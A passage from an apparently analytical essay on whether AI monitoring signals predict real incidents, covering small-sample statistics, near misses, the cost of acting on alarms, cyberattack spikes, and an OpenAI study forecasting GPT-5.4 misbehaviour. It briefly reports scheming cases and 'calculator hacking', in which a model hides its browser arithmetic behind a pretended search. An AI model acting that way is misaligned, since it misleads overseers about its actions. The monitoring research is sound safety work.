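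The last row of the table shows that five clusters can be enough for a test, but only if the signal is exceptionally good. If alarms cover 1% of the time, a single hit among the five clusters is enough to pass, with p = 0.049. A signal that catches 30% of clusters has an 83% chance of catching at least one and passing. The result could then depend on one hit, which a wrong date or extra searching for incidents during the alarm could easily produce.

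#### Testing on minor incidents instead

Minor incidents are much more frequent. California's autonomous vehicle companies reported about ten collisions a month, so 25 would accumulate in less than three months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 cases of scheming and related behaviour in six months, none of them catastrophic.

A signal that predicts minor incidents may not predict severe ones. Blocked fraud attempts might rise when thousands of amateurs copy a trick from social media, and some of them might succeed in small frauds. A skilled criminal planning a large fraud would try to avoid the filter, so the number of blocked attempts might not rise. If small and large frauds have different causes in this way, even a perfect test on small frauds would not show whether the signal predicts large ones.

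The company could test the signal on minor incidents and then check whether it also catches the few severe ones. But this check can detect only a very large difference between the hit rates for minor and severe incidents. A signal with a 30% hit rate misses five severe incidents in a row 17% of the time. It would have to miss nine in a row before the company could reject a 30% hit rate at the 5% level.

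Near misses would be a better substitute if they had the same causes as severe incidents and differed only in luck. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues report that no widely adopted system collects them for AI.

### When a good signal is not worth acting on

A signal can pass every test and still cause greater losses than it prevents, as Riedel expected of many earthquake prediction schemes. Checking for this requires comparing the losses from using the signal with the losses from ignoring it.

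Suppose alarms cover ten of 100 weeks. Ten clusters occur, each in a different week, and three start during alarms, so the gain is 3. Extra review costs the company $40,000 a week and prevents half the clusters that would otherwise start that week. The table shows the total cost of review and incidents under three policies.

| Cost of one cluster | No extra review | Review during alarms | Review every week |
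|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2.0 million | $2.1 million | $5.0 million |
| $600,000 | $6.0 million | $5.5 million | $7.0 million |
| $3 million | $30.0 million | $25.9 million | $19.0 million |

The signal is equally accurate in all three rows, but acting on it is the best policy only in the second. When a cluster costs $200,000, ten weeks of review cost $400,000 but prevent only $300,000 of losses. When a cluster costs $3 million, the seven misses are so expensive that the company should review every week regardless of the signal.

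Review is worthwhile in any week when

probability of a cluster × share prevented × cost of a cluster > cost of review

The probability of a cluster is 30% in alarm weeks and 7/90, or about 8%, in other weeks. The signal is therefore useful when a cluster costs between about $270,000 and $1.03 million. More data would make the company more certain of the gain but wouldn't widen that range.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether monitors can predict that a language model's training run will fail. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per five successful runs, the best monitor caught 41% of failures, about twice the false alarm rate. Stopping runs at the alarm saved an average of 20% of the training budget per failed run but lost 17% per successful run. A third of the 300 test runs failed, so the monitor would have saved about 20 full training budgets and lost about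 34. It would save more than it lost only if more than 46% of runs failed.

Jackson separates the scientific question from the policy question. If a forecast gives probabilities, researchers can test them directly and leave the alarm threshold to whoever bears the consequences. The company could publish a probability each week and evaluate it with the betting test. It could then change its threshold as the consequences change without invalidating the test.

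### Published tests of AI warning signals

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an AI monitoring signal, such as a count of abuse attempts or near misses, predicts later real incidents, though existing studies each cover part of the problem. Safety evaluations are not an established substitute, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

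#### Spikes in cyberattacks

The published signal most similar to blocked misuse attempts comes from ordinary cybersecurity. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet traffic and sells warnings based on it, identified 216 spikes in attacks on products such as firewalls. Of these, 50% were followed within three weeks by the disclosure of a new vulnerability in the same technology, and 80% within six weeks. GreyNoise calls this an early warning signal, but its summary doesn't say how often a disclosure would follow by chance.

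Chance could explain both percentages. If a technology averaged one new disclosure every four weeks, and disclosures followed a Poisson process, 53% of randomly chosen moments would be followed by at least one disclosure within three weeks, and 78% within six.

In a later study of 18 vendors over 103 days, a disclosure followed about half of the spikes within three weeks and nearly two-thirds within six, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If disclosures came at a constant rate, 50% within three weeks would imply 75% within six, so these came somewhat sooner after the spikes than a constant rate predicts. The spikes might be a real warning, but the same pattern would appear if some vendors disclose vulnerabilities often and others rarely. GreyNoise could check by counting how often disclosures by the same vendors follow randomly chosen dates within the same periods.

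#### Company risk disclosures

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before an incident of that type occurred, and compared the result with chance. Companies had given such warnings before 45% of the 1,901 incidents. The figure was still 45% when the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year.

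The total combines types of incident with different results. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 62% of system failures, compared with 54% after shuffling. For harms to society, such as disinformation, the figures were 1% and 29%. The study examined what companies disclose, not whether disclosures predict when incidents will happen.

#### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of predictions about a deployed AI system. The OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. An automatic grader then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These rates were the forecast for GPT-5.4 after its release.

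The researchers publicly registered their forecasts, baselines and statistical tests. One baseline, a form of history-only forecast, assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The other used OpenAI's existing evaluations, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before and covered nine of the 20 kinds.

The simulation did not forecast better overall than the previous rates. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better on the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error for eight of them. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while pretending to search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

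The p-values changed considerably between versions of the analysis.

| Version | p-value against previous rates | p-value against existing evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from an improved simulation, registered on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Analysis after correcting two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team registered the second version before anyone had looked at the results, and found two errors afterwards. One was in the calculation of the estimates from existing evaluations, and the other was a mistyped rate for the previous model, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Without the registered versions, readers would have seen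 only that p-value and not the corrections behind it.

The test also treats the 20 kinds of misbehaviour as independent, although they all come from one release and one simulation. Like clustered incidents, they may provide less evidence than their number suggests. The forecasts are of how often a grader finds misbehaviour, not when someone is harmed. The simulation can also miss rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.
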